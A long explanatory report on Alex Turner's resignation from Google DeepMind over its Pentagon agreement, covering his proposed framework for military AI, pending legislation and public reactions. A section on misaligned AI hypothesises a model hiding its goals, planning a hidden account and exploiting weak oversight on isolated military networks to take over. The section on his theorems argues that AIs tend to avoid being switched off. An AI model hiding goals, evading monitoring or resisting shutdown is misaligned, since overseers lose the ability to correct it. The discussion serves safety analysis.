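A system also fails if it recommends targets so quickly, or in such numbers, that nobody can properly evaluate them, "regardless of whether a human is nominally present". Turner sets no maximum speed. A minute might be enough to confirm a tank in an empty desert but far too little to assess a flat in a crowded building. The panel would consider the number of recommendations per reviewer, the time available for each, the quality of the information, the design of the screen and the pace of operations.

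That flexibility would be a problem in a contract. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts, unlike policies, cannot tolerate ambiguity, because a supplier has to price each obligation and an official has to apply it. She was writing about a data protection clause, but a supplier bidding to build a targeting tool under Standard 1 would face the same problem, because it would not know in advance how slow the tool had to be.

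To judge a system, the company would ask to see the government's legal analysis of how the system will be used. Turner compares this to the weapons reviews under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. (The United States has not ratified that protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.) A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then verify compliance.

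"Force" includes causing pain or injury as well as death, so a police robot that fired rubber bullets would count. It also covers attacks on power stations or water plants that people depend on. The Framework exempts several uses from Standard 1:

- Automatic defence against missiles, drones and other weapons already in flight towards people or property.
- Intelligence analysis that supports a human's targeting decision, if it complies with Standard 2.
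- Logistics, planning and communications.
- Research and development that stops short of live operations against real targets.

The exemption for defence covers a hypersonic missile and a swarm of drones, the two scenarios that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put to Anthropic. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* objects to granting such exceptions one at a time, because anyone could think of a dozen more. Turner's general definition reduces the need for further exceptions but doesn't remove it. It would still require a human decision to fire back at the missile's launcher, and a commander who expected a second missile within seconds might want an exception for that too.

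### Standard 2: no untargeted profiling

Standard 2 forbids using the company's AI to produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about individuals from bulk data. The exceptions are people whom investigators already have specific reasons to suspect, and known parties to an armed conflict. Bulk data means any dataset about a substantial number of people, however the agency obtained it, and Turner explicitly includes data bought from brokers. To counter the argument that buying records is not "collection", he applies the standard as soon as the data enters a system where the company's AI processes it.

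This would rule out the AI profiling that Google's agreement appears to allow. An agency could not, for example, have Gemini search a city's location records for residents whom foreign spies might recruit. A general order covering everyone in the city would not be enough, because Turner requires facts about each person.

The protections depend on who and where the person is:

| Who | What the Framework requires |
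|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone on US soil | Legal process for that individual, issued or approved by a federal judge, with no exception for national security |
| People elsewhere | Specific reasons to suspect the individual, or an authorised operation against someone already identified |
| People in war zones abroad | An authorised military operation, in which AI may also pick out previously unknown individuals; Standard 1 governs any attack on them |

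Some rules apply everywhere. The analysis must be proportionate to the security interest, and an agency may not start it solely because of someone's religion, ethnicity or political opinions. AI output alone cannot justify further AI scrutiny. If Gemini flagged a man because of his travel, an investigator would need independent evidence about him before putting him under sustained analysis.

Americans also keep their stronger protection when an agency picks up their data by accident while watching foreigners, a case that OpenAI's contract may not cover.

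Standard 2 is very strict inside the United States. Read literally, it would require a detective with good reason to suspect someone to go to a judge before asking an AI system to analyse that person's records, although police do much of their ordinary work without a judge's approval. The standard is looser abroad. An army in a war zone could use the company's AI to search a whole population for unknown fighters, and people wrongly identified would depend on Standard 1 for protection. Turner acknowledges in a footnote that the moral case against profiling does not depend on nationality and that his tiers reflect political and legal realities.

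He also exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". The exemption is sensible for a census, but an immigration agency could openly announce a programme that ranked visa holders by risk and describe it as routine administration.

### Where the AI may run

A company can enforce these limits only if it knows what its customer is doing. Any use that touches either Standard must therefore run in the company's own cloud, or on the customer's premises with a live connection to the company. Software would monitor use for suspicious patterns, and staff with security clearance would have access to the system. The company must be able to cut off a customer within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the customer has broken a Standard.

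Turner expected resistance to cutting off service during a military operation. His proposal would leave that decision to the Chief Scientist and the chief executive, who could block some functions rather than all if a full suspension would endanger people. But if a customer obstructed the monitoring, the company would have to suspend service within 15 days.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) gives a good reason for relying on technical controls. A supplier that disputes the government's conduct usually has to keep working and seek compensation later, so a ruling in its favour may come months or years after the forbidden use. Controls built into the service might prevent that use. Tillipman thought they were potentially the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement.

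The company can't monitor its models or intervene on an isolated network, so Turner would allow only narrow models there, each built for one job such as translation, transcription or predicting when engines need repair. Researchers would first remove the model's other abilities, for example by unlearning (training a model to lose a skill) or ablation (disabling the parts of the network that support it). The customer's licence would expire after 12 months unless the company renewed it.

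Google's agreement instead puts a general-purpose model on classified networks. Under the Framework, even a targeting tool with excellent human control could not run on a network Google could not monitor. The tool might be allowed if Google ran a classified data centre with its own cleared staff, which is close to what OpenAI describes.

### The Review Body

The seven members of the Review Body would include at least four people from AI research and development and two from teams that supply the public sector. The remaining seat would go to someone from another field, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. The Chief Scientist would appoint all seven, normally for two years. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearance and give the others unclassified summaries of secret projects. At least four full-time staff would support the body.

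The panel would have to review contracts that might involve targeting or profiling before they were signed. It would have ten business days from receiving complete documents, and could take ten more. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes this as capping delays at ten days, which leaves out the extension. Other contracts could go ahead at once, with a review within 15 business days.

If the panel found that a contract broke a Standard, the Chief Scientist or the chief executive could still approve it by giving the panel a written explanation. So the Standards, which Turner calls red lines, would bind customers more firmly than the company's own leaders. The panel's only real veto would be over monitoring, because nobody could remove the systems that detect violations without its approval.

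Turner's proposal relies on disclosure rather than a veto. Each year the panel would tell all staff who work on relevant AI how many contracts it had reviewed, how many broke a Standard and how often leadership had overruled it. Staff would not see the reasons, but an employee assigned to a project could ask whether it complied. If leadership had overruled the panel on that project, the company could not force the employee to keep working on it.

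Management could dissolve or weaken the panel only after giving staff 30 days' notice, and would have to disclose any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons without drawing attention to it.

### Two contracts, step by step

Suppose the army wants Gemini to translate repair manuals for an ally's mechanics. Google's sales staff check that this work is not on the panel's list of risky categories, then sign the contract. Within 15 business days, the panel confirms that the contract involves no targeting or profiling. If the army wants the service on an isolated network, Google supplies a model that can do little except translate and licenses it for one year.

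Eight months later, an intelligence unit uses the model to translate thousands of private messages from a foreign city, then asks another company's AI which senders are hostile. Google's model has only translated the messages, but it is now part of a profiling system. Google cannot see this, so when the licence comes up for renewal, it has to rely largely on what the army tells it.

Now suppose the army wants a tool that recommends targets for air strikes. These figures are invented, including an assumption that a reviewer needs eight minutes to study the images, look for civilians and consider the law:

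| Invented figures | Original design | Slower design |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per hour | 240 | 24 |
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Recommendations per reviewer per hour | 60 | 6 |
| Minutes available for each | 1 | 10 |

The contract would go through these steps:

1. Google sends the panel the contract, the design and the army's legal analysis. If the tool is meant for an isolated network, it fails immediately.
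2. Within ten business days, the panel finds that the original design breaks Standard 1, because reviewers have one minute for a job that takes eight.
3. The panel reports this to the Chief Scientist within two business days. The Chief Scientist then has two more to approve the contract anyway or refer it to the chief executive.
4. Google asks the army to adopt the slower design. If the army agrees, reviewers have enough time, and the panel can look at the remaining factors, such as the quality of the images.
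5. If the army refuses, the chief executive can turn down the contract or sign it with a written explanation.
6. If the chief executive signs and most of the panel still objects, the yearly report records both the override and the continued disagreement. Engineers on the project can find out about the override and ask to leave.

Five of the seven members could also send their objection to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. This step is flawed because the two public-sector members must withdraw from any contract that their own team negotiated, and the remaining five would then all have to agree. An objection under Standard 2 would be impossible in such cases because it needs six votes. Turner could probably have accepted losing the provision, since he included it partly as something to concede in negotiations.

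### Would the Pentagon have accepted it?

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused, and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he replies that Google could then have walked away. He also thinks that if Google had shown its independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, about two weeks before Turner wrote the Framework, so by then a coalition would have needed OpenAI to reopen its contract.

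The Pentagon might have accepted parts of the proposal. It had already agreed to OpenAI's technical controls, including safety filters. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the quality of the company's models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

The Pentagon would have been much less willing to accept Google's power to suspend service. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling its AI during an operation. Turner's 72-hour rule would have brought that risk back. Even if the Pentagon had signed, Google might not have been able to use the power in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military had a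 replacement.

### Could it have restrained Google?

Demis Hassabis had already argued against panels of this kind, telling his biographer that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...". Turner replies that an executive with a say in the decisions faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues, and has no duty to report what happened.

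DeepMind's first ethics board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed, according to a timeline by Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher, quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The Framework's notice period, full-time staff and protected budget would have made it difficult for the panel to lapse in the same way, but they would not have made Google's leaders follow its advice. Google signed the Pentagon agreement in April despite a letter from hundreds of its employees, so a number in an internal report probably would not have stopped it. The right to leave a project that went ahead against the panel's advice might have mattered more, at least if the project needed people who were hard to replace.

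The Framework also has a legal weakness. Turner says the panel's deliberations would be privileged because a company lawyer would take part, so a court could not force the company to reveal them. He adds that the company could choose to reveal some in its own defence. But American courts protect communications made to obtain legal advice, and a lawyer's presence does not make an ordinary compliance meeting privileged. Most federal appeals courts have also refused to let a company waive privilege for one audience and keep it against others. A company that shows a court helpful documents may have to hand over related, less helpful ones.

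This matters because Turner presents the Framework partly as protection against lawsuits. He cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, though he concedes that no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a similar basis. Records of careful reviews could help a company show it had not been negligent, but they could hurt its defense if they showed the chief executive overruling a warning. If the company's lawyers doubted the privilege would hold, they might press the panel to write down less.

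A customer that holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) may be able to retrain it and recover abilities the company removed. Turner does not claim that removal is permanent. He asks only that recovering the abilities be less worthwhile than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere, and his proposal would have researchers reassess this every year. The Pentagon has seven other suppliers for its classified networks, so it would rarely have a reason to tamper with Google's model. For the same reason, removal would do more to keep Google out of forbidden work than to prevent that work.

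The proposal depends heavily on the Chief Scientist, who appoints the panel, can remove members and can overrule its findings. Turner chose this deliberately, because he was already relying on Jeff Dean and wanted a system that required trusting only one person, and only until the seats were filled. If the Chief Scientist left, the panel's chair would inherit these powers. When Dean left in August, that rule would have kept Google from handing control of the panel to a more compliant executive, but it would not have helped if the first Chief Scientist had chosen weak members.

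### Can contracts replace law?

Even a perfect version of the Framework would have applied only to companies that adopted it. Tillipman objects to setting rules for military AI through contracts at all. Contracts bind only those who sign them, can be amended in private, and are made without the public debate that comes before a law. They also get complicated when a model reaches the military through another contractor, as Claude did through Palantir. Turner tried to solve this last problem by requiring each contractor to pass the limits on to the next.

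In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, David Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, agrees with Anthropic's limits but thinks that voters' representatives should set them. A new chief executive could drop a company's limits, and shareholders might press for it. He also worries that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about the administration's plans and had less reason to demand a law.

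The Framework is quite vulnerable to that criticism because its yearly report would go to employees, not the public. But Turner did not intend the Framework to replace legislation. The Chief Scientist and five panel members could retire a Standard if Congress passed binding, independently enforced rules that were at least as strict. He also argues that a company forced to sign a bad contract could still lobby for better laws.

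Readers argued over the same point in the comments on *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. One thought Turner's failure showed only that petitions are weak, and was a reason to invest in enforceable laws. Another replied that the Framework would itself have enforced commitments Google had already made, and that no law lets a government sue a company for changing its mind.

Private limits need not compete with legislation. Anthropic's refusal turned an obscure question about contract wording into a national dispute. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that within two weeks Senate Democrats were drafting legislation on the same two issues. Gantt could answer that this happened only because the Pentagon said no. Either way, new laws would make "any lawful use" a more meaningful limit. Platformer pointed out during the dispute that no statute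 addressed autonomous weapons.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to her office (2026), it would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Her summary of the bill, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The clause on weapons is less absolute. As quoted by Responsible Statecraft, it forbids killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", wording that is close to the Pentagon's existing directive and weaker than Standard 1.

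Two more bills followed in the Senate in June. Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed human oversight and a manual override for AI weapons "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", along with a ban on using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States (Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026)). Their limit on weapons would loosen as the technology improved, much as Anthropic's objection might. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit most fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance of Americans (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). She had no co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the annual defence bill (Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026)).

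A bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs has the most in common with Turner's proposal. It would require human oversight or approval whenever the military intentionally kills with an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). Turner's Standard 2 has a similar check for profiling, since it does not let AI output serve as its own justification.

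These ideas have their best chance in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Slotkin told NOTUS that the Senate version's base text included some limits on AI, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep humans responsible for lethal force. But the House version had less on the subject, and the new rules' path to final passage was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

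By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

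## Why did Turner resign, and how did Google answer?

Turner resigned because he believed that the agreement broke DeepMind's commitments and that people who kept building Gemini would share responsibility for what the Pentagon did with it. He also found he could no longer work after Google signed. Google defended the agreement in the spring, but neither the company nor Hassabis appears to have publicly answered the essay Turner published in July.

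### His reasons

Turner began his thread on X, which he reproduced in his newsletter's copy of *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by saying that the laboratory "broke its founding promise". He meant the condition of the 2014 sale. His Transformer article quotes Hassabis's description of it: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That wording supports the broad reading over the narrow one about weapons. But if the condition covered the merged laboratory's products, Google had already broken it by December 2025, when it put Gemini on the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Turner stayed after that, but he saw the classified agreement as a more serious breach, and perhaps "the clearest red line Google's Gemini project will ever face".

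He also objected to what his own work would now support. In February he had told colleagues that their work should improve Gemini for customers, not make autonomous weapons more capable. Under the agreement, staff could no longer separate the two. Turner's consistency training, for example, taught Gemini to ignore misleading cues in a prompt, which could help an officer choosing targets as much as a student checking homework. This objection also applies to employees who never signed the 2018 pledge, because it depends on what they are building.

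His last reason was more personal. When Google signed, he writes, "I just couldn't do any more work. My brain said 'no.'" On his next visit, the office felt like his old high school, a place that had once been the centre of his life but where he no longer belonged.

Turner had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realised that Google would probably sign and that he might do better safety work elsewhere. He believes he would have stayed "a few more months" without the agreement. The agreement is better described as hastening a departure he was already considering, though Kanchwala takes Turner's remark to mean that the signing caused him to leave and that he had no earlier plan to go. Turner had no job lined up. He says he did not approach rival laboratories, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he published the essay. This makes it hard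 to argue that he left for a better-paid job and presented the move as a protest.

### The argument from the 2018 pledge

Turner has a stricter argument for people who signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. When he published the essay, Dean, Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, had all signed it and all still worked at Google. His argument has these steps:

1. The signatories promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
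2. The Pentagon wants to use AI in such weapons.
3. Google supplies the Pentagon with Gemini and has given up the power to restrict how the Pentagon uses it.
4. A signatory who stays at Google goes on improving Gemini.
5. People support a use if they knowingly improve a product for a customer who wants it for that use, and have no way to prevent it.
6. Therefore, a signatory who stays at Google breaks the promise.

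Turner does not spell out step 5, but his conclusion depends on it. As evidence that the Pentagon wants these weapons, he notes that in 2026 it asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the US Marines. The comparison shows serious interest, although the autonomous weapons budget might include drones whose operators approve every strike.

He gives signatories three honest options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say plainly that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. He does not accept staying and saying nothing while still holding the pledge. In the Transformer article he adds that a signatory who fought the agreement and lost would still be bound, because a pledge has to hold even when keeping it requires sacrifice. He also thinks that if safety researchers do nothing when a company crosses the line they care about most, companies and governments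 will take their next commitment less seriously.

Turner overreaches when he says the 2025 revision of Google's AI Principles also appears to violate the pledge. Dropping the ban on weapons made it easier for Google to take on weapons work later, but did not itself help anyone develop or use a weapon.

### Is failing to forbid a use the same as supporting it?

Turner anticipates that a signatory might say Google merely declined to forbid autonomous weapons, which is different from supporting them. He answers that the contract leaves signatories uncertain about how the Pentagon uses Gemini, but "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

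Allowing a use is different from supporting it, but that distinction is a much weaker defence for Google here. The Pentagon says it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, yet it insisted on terms that do not rule them out. Google has also reportedly agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety filters when the government asks. That would be active help, which goes further than permission.

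Turner's remark about the blindfold proves less than he suggests. It does show that signatories cannot excuse themselves by saying they would quit if they learned of a forbidden use, because on a classified network they would probably never learn of it. Turner points out that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. But not knowing about a use is different from supporting it. To show support, Turner would also have to show that Gemini contributes to autonomous weapons, or is likely to, and there is no public evidence that it has contributed.

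A signatory's closeness to the product also matters. Dean helped lead the Gemini project, so he had a weaker defence than someone who worked only on, say, weather forecasting. A signatory who builds AI services at Microsoft or Amazon, which accepted similar terms, would face the same charge.

Turner's demand for an explanation is easier to defend than his claim that the signatories broke their promise. A signatory who thinks supplying Gemini does not amount to supporting autonomous weapons could explain why in a paragraph, and others could judge the reasoning.

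### Misaligned AI on an isolated network

Turner argues that the agreement also raises the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A system with unintended goals would probably hide them, because people would shut it down if they found out. He thinks one of the best ways to catch such a system is to read its chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. These notes don't perfectly reflect the model's reasoning, but he considers them extremely informative.

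Google DeepMind discusses this kind of monitoring in its Frontier Safety Framework, a company policy on severe risks from advanced models that is separate from Turner's Framework. Turner expects that any credible safety case for Gemini would rely heavily on it. (A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system will not cause catastrophic harm.)

Suppose a military headquarters uses Gemini to manage its computer accounts, and the model writes in its notes that it will create a hidden account for itself. On Google's commercial service, software could flag the note and a trained employee could investigate, but on an isolated network the note would never reach Google. Turner thinks that by default the military will not have people trained to look for it. He adds that a military network would be an attractive target for a misaligned AI because it would combine weak oversight with access to powerful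 decision-makers and infrastructure, so an AI could take over with a smaller advantage in ability than it would need elsewhere.

The isolation is well established, but the shortage of trained staff is Turner's assumption. Neither Google nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly who, if anyone, will check Gemini's reasoning. Hegseth put speed ahead of alignment in his January memorandum and ordered AI agents for managing battles, which gives some grounds for worry. An agent that can act has more opportunity to do harm than a model that only answers questions. But monitoring software could run inside the isolated network, and Google may have its own security-cleared staff there, as OpenAI says it does. Turner's essay gives no example of Gemini itself deceiving its users in this way.

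Hassabis also takes this kind of danger seriously. In a separate essay, quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he wrote that developers will need "robust safeguards to maintain control" of AI systems that improve themselves. He proposed a standards body that would review companies' models, submitted voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Those reviews might catch a deceptive model early, but they would not show what a model did later on a closed network.

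A contract with strict red lines would leave the same gap if the model ran where no trained person could watch it, so this part of Turner's case has little to do with the phrase "any lawful use". Anthropic, which Turner holds up as the company that kept its commitments, could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude either. Turner's Framework addresses the problem by allowing only narrow models on isolated networks. He also hopes the military will develop its own expertise with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

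People can share Turner's objection to the agreement without accepting this argument. According to Biddle, Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned in October, left over current military contracts, not speculative fears about an AI apocalypse.

### How the essay spread

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* takes an estimated 54 minutes to read, according to Turner's website. He also posted it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. His thread on X and the Transformer article made the same case more briefly.

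In the thread, Turner wrote that Google had sold its AI to the military "without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". In his longer essay, he explains that the contract does mention these uses, but only in non-binding "should not" language.

News coverage began within days. Business Insider's *A DeepMind researcher resigned over its AI military deal* presented the resignation as part of a wider backlash inside Google. Kanchwala covered it for an Indian newspaper on 17 July, and Sina's *原则都是骗人的！DeepMind科学家辞职曝光内幕* (2026) followed in Chinese the next day. Sina's headline called Google's principles a deception and added that the company wanted to build AI weapons, a claim Turner had not made. The OECD database of AI incidents classed the matter as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had reported a specific harm.

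The science journalist John Horgan commented under the Transformer article that he had cited Turner in a review of *The Odyssey*.

### What Google, Hassabis and Dean have said

Google's defence dates from the weeks around the signing, when its spokesperson called the terms industry-standard and Kent Walker wrote his memo to staff. Fortune (2026) described the company's tone in early May as "defiant" and quoted Turner's post on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." Liguori, who was still at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* quotes her as saying, "But it's all left very broad."

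Hassabis had defended Google's position in an interview after the 2025 revision of the AI Principles, so he was not replying to Turner. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes the interviewer asking whether he had compromised by letting armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, buy DeepMind's technology. Hassabis said he did not think so. He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that this also helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care, but did not explain why that would require dropping a ban on weapons.

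"Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis said in the same answer. He said the fundamental principle was to weigh benefits and risks carefully and proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. On his last day at Google DeepMind, Turner pointed out in the internal discussion channel that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Many colleagues replied that they were disappointed. Turner also thinks a promise to weigh each case is not a principle, because nobody can violate it.

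Google kept the weighing of benefits against risks but dropped the bans, so Hassabis's statement is accurate about one part of the principles and wrong about the whole. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* takes a similar view. It would have accepted an admission that Pichai had overruled Hassabis, but blames Hassabis for acting as though nothing had happened.

Turner calls the argument about democracies a false choice. Even if the United States would lose to authoritarian rivals without autonomous weapons, he writes, that would not mean Google should give the Pentagon everything it demands. Google could supply AI for the uses it considered ethical and refuse the rest. But the Pentagon was not letting suppliers choose which uses to allow. Google's realistic alternative was to stay out of classified work, and Hassabis could argue that this would have done less for democracies than doing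 the work.

Hassabis gave his biographer another reason to avoid fixed limits, saying it was unrealistic to set bright lines years in advance because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". That is a serious objection to the 2018 pledge, a bright line that he signed. If Hassabis no longer stands by the pledge, Turner would consider it honest for him to say so and give this reason, but Hassabis does not appear to have done so.

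Dean does not seem to have replied to Turner either. Before Google signed, he had publicly reaffirmed the pledge and agreed that the last thing he wanted was AI for mass surveillance of Americans. He left Google three weeks after the essay appeared and did not publicly link his departure to the Pentagon.

### What readers objected to

Most commenters on LessWrong praised Turner, but some questioned his motives or judgement. A moderator was unsure whether the essay belonged on the site's front page. He or she thought it was partly a detailed account of how a company governs itself and partly a "social move", an attempt to make people think worse of Google DeepMind. The essay stayed on the front page because the moderator expected it to remain relevant for years.

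The same concern applies more strongly to the people Turner named. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* asks readers not to focus their blame on Dean, who went further than almost anyone else at Google. Turner says he respects Dean for signing the brief supporting Anthropic.

In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says readers cannot verify his brief descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. He also says that to keep them brief, he cut material that would have supported his arguments, a claim readers also cannot verify.

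Turner agrees that nobody owed him help and that people need not speak out on every issue. But he thinks it fair to criticise someone who promised to act and then did not, or who built a public reputation on opposing the thing in question. He argues that saving influence for a more important moment could explain avoiding a public statement, but not refusing a private introduction, which he says would have used up none. He probably underestimates how much influence an introduction can use up. Executives may be less willing to listen next time to a well-known scientist who lobbies them on behalf of an employee's campaign.

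Turner also holds Trump, Hegseth and Pichai responsible, but he focuses more on people with stated ethical commitments because he had some hope of persuading them. People who never made a public promise escape this kind of criticism, which could make others less willing to make one.

Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration explains part of the silence. He quotes an April 2025 interview, given a year before Google signed the agreement, in which Geoffrey Hinton criticised the company by name. Hinton said he was "very disappointed" that Google had gone back on its promise about military AI, and speculated that it feared ill-treatment if it refused to make weapons.

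Other readers thought Google had little choice. One compared large technology companies to wartime Bulgaria, which signed agreements with Nazi Germany and then let administrative problems get in the way of carrying them out. In the LessWrong comments on *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner replied that deliberate incompetence is often a smart strategy, but he did not see how Google could use it under a contract that gives it no veto and requires it to change its safety filters. He also could not think of a Google leader who would want to. His impression was that Pichai was adapting to the political climate, that Hassabis had convinced himself the agreement was right, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin supported it. His impression of Brin is open to doubt, because Hinton had said in his interview that Brin disliked the military use of AI.

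Anthropic's experience also suggests that Google could have survived a refusal. As another reader pointed out, Amazon and Google kept selling Anthropic the computing power it needed, although Anthropic could not have been sure they would when it refused. Google is much larger and owns its data centres.

One comment criticised Turner for being too generous to Anthropic. He had written that "ethics won" there when the company's commitment came under pressure. The commenter replied that Anthropic is still proud of working with the US military and is willing to let the military use Claude to recommend targets. Turner's own proposal supports this criticism. Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons, but Standard 1 of the Framework would also rule out tools that recommend targets faster than people can assess them.

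The same commenter called Turner's expectations "overly optimistic, bordering on outright naive", arguing that chief executives rarely try to win over ordinary employees and that technology workers need unions if they want real leverage. Turner had expected his appeal to Dean to fail and had ruled out strikes from the start. He does not appear to have answered the point about unions.

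## What has Turner argued since leaving, including against Liron Shapira?

Since leaving Google DeepMind, Turner has warned that AI could kill everyone, although he had spent years criticising some of the best-known arguments for that fear. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in New Delhi on 23 October 2026, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

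Turner reportedly also debated Liron Shapira, a prominent believer in AI doom, in August, but no recording or transcript has surfaced. Their other published work shows where they disagree.

### Shapira's case for doom

Shapira is a tech entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. He and his guests often compare their "P(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. In the 2024 debate *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his at about 50%, while Hanson, an economist, put his below 1%. Shapira's estimate had not changed by summer 2026, judging by the title of an interview he gave then, *Living with a 50% P(doom)*.

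On 6 June 2026 he defended his position at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, against one challenger after another, with the audience voting on when to bring in the next. Shapira, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, sets out the three claims he defended:

1. "Godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon.
2. People will fail to align the first such systems.
3. Even if they succeed, "the equilibrium is lethal".

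An equilibrium is a state that competing parties settle into. Shapira's notes for the event link to Hanson's idea of the "dream time", an era of slack before resources become scarce. So the third claim is probably about competition, which could displace humans even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

### The theorems on power-seeking

Turner once supplied the mathematics for a standard argument behind the second claim. Some steps are useful for almost any goal. An animal has to stay alive whether it is looking for food or a mate. Likewise, an AI with almost any goal would do better if nobody switched it off. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, and in 2019 Turner thought it should be provable.

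Over the next two years he worked out a measure of how much a system can achieve from a given situation, which he called POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

*s* is the situation, and R is a reward function, which gives every situation a score. V is the highest total score the system could collect from *s* onwards, with scores discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. Turner subtracts R(s) because the system gets the score for its present situation whatever it does next. He then averages over many randomly chosen reward functions, and the fraction at the front turns the total into a score per step. A situation has high POWER if a system in it could do well at many different goals.

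Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or walk into a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room the robot can never leave. "Off" and the three rooms each get a random score between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets one score, which averages 0.5, so its POWER is 0.5. A robot in the hall can choose the room with the highest score, which averages 0.75, so its POWER is 0.75.

If the robot cares only about where it ends up, it should accept being switched off only when "off" has the highest score of the four outcomes. That is true for a quarter of possible goals, and for the other three-quarters the robot does better by avoiding the switch. With 99 rooms, it would do better by avoiding the switch for 99% of possible goals.

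Turner proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2021. His proof relies on symmetry. If "off" is the best outcome under a goal, swapping its score with that of one of the rooms produces a goal under which staying on is best, and with three rooms there are three such swaps. A paper accepted the following year extended the result from perfect decision-makers to a much broader class.

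The theorems are based on counting goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. If a company trained the robot to switch off when asked, the robot might end up with one of the goals in the remaining quarter. In October 2024, Turner wrote on his TurnTrout research page that he was proud of the 281 theorems he had proved, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper. He feared it misled people into thinking that the best possible behaviour for a given reward is a useful guide to what a system will do after real training.

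### Reward and what a trained system wants

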